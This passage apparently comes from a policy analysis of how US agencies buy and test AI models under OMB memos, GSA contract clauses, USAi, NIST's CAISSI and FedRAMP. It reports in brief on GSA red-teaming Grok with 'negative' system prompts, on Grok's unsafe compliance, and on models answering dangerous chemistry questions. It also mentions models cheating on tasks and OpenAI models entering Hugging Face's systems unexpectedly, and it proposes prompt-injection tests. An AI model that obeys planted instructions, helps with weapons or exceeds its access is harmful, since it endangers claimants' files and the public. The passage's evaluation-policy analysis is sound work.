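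M-26-04 carries out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". It applies to any language model an agency buys, for any use outside national security systems. Contracts must include two principles. The first requires the model to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, and the second requires it to be politically neutral. The truthfulness principle suits the benefits agency well, because a model that leaves an unclear date blank complies better than one that guesses.

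As evidence, an agency must ask the vendor for at least its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. It may also ask for more, such as accuracy scores on ambiguous questions or the results of bias tests. All of this material comes from the vendor. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism seems right, although a vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose its contract. OMB also recognizes that when an agency buys a hosted model through an intermediary, how much the agency can learn depends on whether the developer will cooperate.

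| Date | What agencies had to do | Memo |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Publish a plan for complying with M-25-21 | M-25-21 |
| December 11, 2025 | Start including the two principles in new solicitations for language models | M-26-04 |
| December 29, 2025 | Develop a policy on generative AI | M-25-21 |
| March 11, 2026 | Update purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report violations | M-26-04 |
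| April 3, 2026 | Document the required practices for high-impact AI, or stop using it | M-25-21 |

Agencies are supposed to add the principles to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they extend those contracts. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

GSA went further in a contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. The clause lets the government run automated tests of a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend use of the model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors only have to make "reasonable efforts" to keep the model factual. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir had objected to an earlier draft, in part because it relied on the term "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

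The clause also partly solves the notice problem. A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens a model's guardrails, makes it more biased, or makes its answers less truthful. FedRAMP's notice of an adaptive change can come later and doesn't have to mention any of those effects. But the contractor has to detect the decline first, and a cloud provider that has never tried its models on medical files may not. The clause binds only the contracts that include it, though contracting officers may choose to add it to older ones.

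### Whether agencies have complied

The 2025 memos kept much of what the Biden administration had required, so agencies had already done some of the work. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that agencies shouldn't need to throw it out.

There is little public evidence of actual testing. Most agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, and Reuters reviewed more than 400 documented uses from 2025. According to The American Bazaar, Reuters found xAI's Grok in only three of them, while products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were far more common. These counts help show which models agencies use, but they aren't evidence that anyone tested them.

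The impact assessments would be better evidence. Agencies have to document them and be ready to report on their practices to OMB, but M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish the assessments. A claimant could learn from the inventory that the benefits agency uses AI on claims, and from a published summary that the agency had waived a requirement, but would not necessarily learn how often the model got dates wrong. Without the assessments, outsiders can't tell how carefully the agency tested the model.

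### GSA's tests and the case of Grok

In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies. By June 2026 more than 25 agencies were using it, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026). It was free until September 2026, when GSA began charging a platform fee plus usage costs.

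In 2025, GSA's AI chief, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop how his team planned to test Grok. The team would run the model without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request), then with a normal one, and then with a "negative" one, presumably written to bring out bad behavior. The results would then go to a safety review. This procedure tests robustness better than anything FedRAMP requires, because it deliberately varies the system prompt.

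Whitman also said that GSA approves "model families", which is convenient but risky. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in the 2026 prompt injection contest suggests that models in the same family can behave differently.

In September 2025, GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents per organization (GSA, 2025). FedScoop noticed that USAi did not offer Grok, although it offered several competitors' models. In August, a GSA spokesperson had said that a model's absence from USAi did not reflect a final decision.

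Safety concerns were likely the main reason Grok was still off USAi in February 2026, based on accounts from people familiar with the matter in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). According to the article, a GSA team had sent top officials a safety report that found Grok's failures went beyond rare cases and showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". GSA staff had meanwhile been ordered to put xAI's logo on the USAi site, which displayed it without offering the model.

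A team under Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, also circulated memos questioning whether Grok met the government's ethical standards. The National Security Agency had found particular security concerns in a classified review in November 2024. The Pentagon still said it looked forward to deploying Grok on its official AI platform. Johnson resigned, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's sources.

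Most of these sources were anonymous, and xAI did not respond to the newspaper. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, replied that GSA rigorously evaluates frontier models and had followed its procedures. An agency that used Grok with good filters should get better results than the "unguarded configurations" did. The report covers versions of Grok that are now old, so it is weak evidence about Grok 4.6, which reached Amazon's government cloud in August.

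The advocacy group Public Citizen wanted OMB to bar Grok from all agencies, according to its *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argued that the administration's own policy did not allow agencies to keep using a system after such evidence appeared. But M-25-21 requires an agency to stop only high-impact uses that fail the required practices, and it has no procedure for banning a model outright. Some officials found Grok good at playing an adversary in war games, where a willingness to behave badly may be an advantage.

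The case is good evidence that a central team can find problems that a FedRAMP assessment isn't designed to find. It also shows that a finding may change little, since GSA's testers apparently kept Grok off one platform but GSA continued to sell it.

### NIST's tests of frontier models

The other central tester is a small NIST center now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements let the government evaluate models before release.

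These companies make most of the models that agencies use, so the center is well placed to advise agencies. But its main concern is national security. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's evaluations focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and it also examines foreign models for hidden behavior. The models named in the summaries of its 2026 publications on NIST's website are Chinese, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so those publications don't help an agency choose between Claude and Gemini.

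The center's newest test deals with misuse safeguards. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, developed with the center, whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question was risky and had little benefit, but they did not. Models usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

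That result about chemistry is worrying, but we can learn little from it about fake letters to claimants. Scale kept the questions secret so that no model could have trained on them, though, and the benefits agency could do the same with a set of old claims. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program will similarly grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

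The center's work with GSA is closer to what a civilian agency needs. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes the agreement they signed in March 2026 to develop ways of evaluating models on USAi. They plan to produce guidelines for testing models before deployment and tools for agencies to measure how well deployed models perform in their own work. If the guidelines are good, the benefits agency would not have to invent its own method for testing a model with hidden instructions planted in letters.

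### The auditors that six companies promised to hire

In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Grok, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31 "to monitor model safety". According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company will also form an internal safety team by that date and announce a process for controls that monitor its models' alignment, so that the models don't get into digital systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

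OpenAI's models did that to Hugging Face in July, and none of the government's other checks addresses alignment as directly. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The companies hire their own auditors, so these auditors could have the same conflict of interest as FedRAMP's assessors. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six companies, so an auditor at OpenAI could examine how GPT-5.1 behaves but might never look at the filters and monitoring that Microsoft puts around it in Azure Government. The published deadlines don't include one for giving agencies the auditors' findings.

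### May an agency demand more of a certified service?

FedRAMP (2026), the public preview of FedRAMP's rules for agencies dated May 4, 2026, forbids an agency to add security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate determines there is a "demonstrable need". This might seem to discourage agencies from testing a model themselves. FedRAMP marked the preview "Needs Review", so an agency should check the wording now in force before relying on the preview.

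The rule's purpose is reasonable, since a shared assessment saves little work if 25 agencies each add their own encryption requirements. But the rule restricts only what an agency may require of a provider, and most behavior tests require nothing from the provider. When the benefits agency runs 300 old claims through its application, it is using the service in the ordinary way. That is still true if it plants hidden instructions in the letters, even though that test is partly about security. OMB's M-25-21 also requires pre-deployment testing for high-impact uses, so FedRAMP almost certainly did not mean to prohibit it.

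The rule would apply if the agency told the provider to screen every letter for hidden instructions. Screening protects claimants' files, so it is a security requirement, and the agency's head or a delegate would have to find a demonstrable need for it. If the model had forwarded files to an outsider in the agency's own test, that result would be excellent evidence of the need. The agency should be free, however, to ask for a contract term requiring the model to get 98 percent of dates right, though the provider may refuse, because a wrong date is not a security failure in FedRAMP's sense.

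Agencies can request information more easily. They may ask general questions about the certification package, such as whether penetration testers tried prompt injection. If they request materials beyond what FedRAMP requires, they have to email FedRAMP afterwards. Taken literally, this rule applies even to requests unrelated to security, such as asking a certified provider for a model card, as M-26-04 requires. The email is a minor nuisance, but it would be worse if a cautious official misread the ban on new requirements as a ban on tests and skipped the tests.

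### Should FedRAMP test behavior too?

OMB and FedRAMP both say the agency should judge its use of AI. OMB's M-25-21 ties an agency's effort to the risk from the AI's "intended use". In *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP describes a provider's package as a record of security decisions for the agency to use in its own risk assessment. Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's former acting director, made a similar point.

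There are good reasons to leave behavior testing to the agencies. An error rate that is fine for press releases could be disastrous for disability claims. Behavior also depends on each agency's settings, so FedRAMP would have to test the model in a standard setup that might not match any agency's. FedRAMP's small staff would have to run the tests, and waiting for them would bring back the delays that FedRAMP has just removed.

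Others in government and industry think agencies shouldn't have to test models alone. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, complained of agencies "solving the same problems over and over and over again", according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). Palmer wants GSA to handle buying and testing once for everyone, through USAi rather than a larger FedRAMP. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that his company could build tests like DualChem in any field, to give the government "a true governmentwide testing capacity". Both organizations have something to sell, since GSA now charges for USAi and Scale makes evaluations.

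Their argument is still good. Testing a model against hostile letters takes skills that a benefits agency may not have, and a small agency has little influence over a developer. Officials also misread the authorization, as FedRAMP has acknowledged, and GSA, its parent agency, has done little to discourage the mistake. When GSA announced the priority for AI services in August 2025, Gruenbaum called faster FedRAMP reviews a step toward getting "trusted AI tools" into use. His colleague Thomas Shedd more exactly described the technologies as vetted "using FedRAMP's security standards", but a busy official could easily remember only "trusted" and "vetted".

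The evidence supports sharing some tests across agencies without having FedRAMP run them. How easily a model obeys hidden instructions, helps with weapons or cheats on tasks depends partly on the model itself, so 40 agencies testing for these separately would duplicate much of the work. The Grok report shows that a central team can run such tests. An agency that handles disability claims would still need to test whether a model dates them correctly. People already misread the FedRAMP certificate as approval of the model, and keeping the shared scores separate from it would avoid adding to that confusion.

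A shared test is useful only if agencies see the result, and the government has done a bad job of sharing results. The public learned what GSA's testers found about Grok from a newspaper, even though GSA announced the model's price in a press release.
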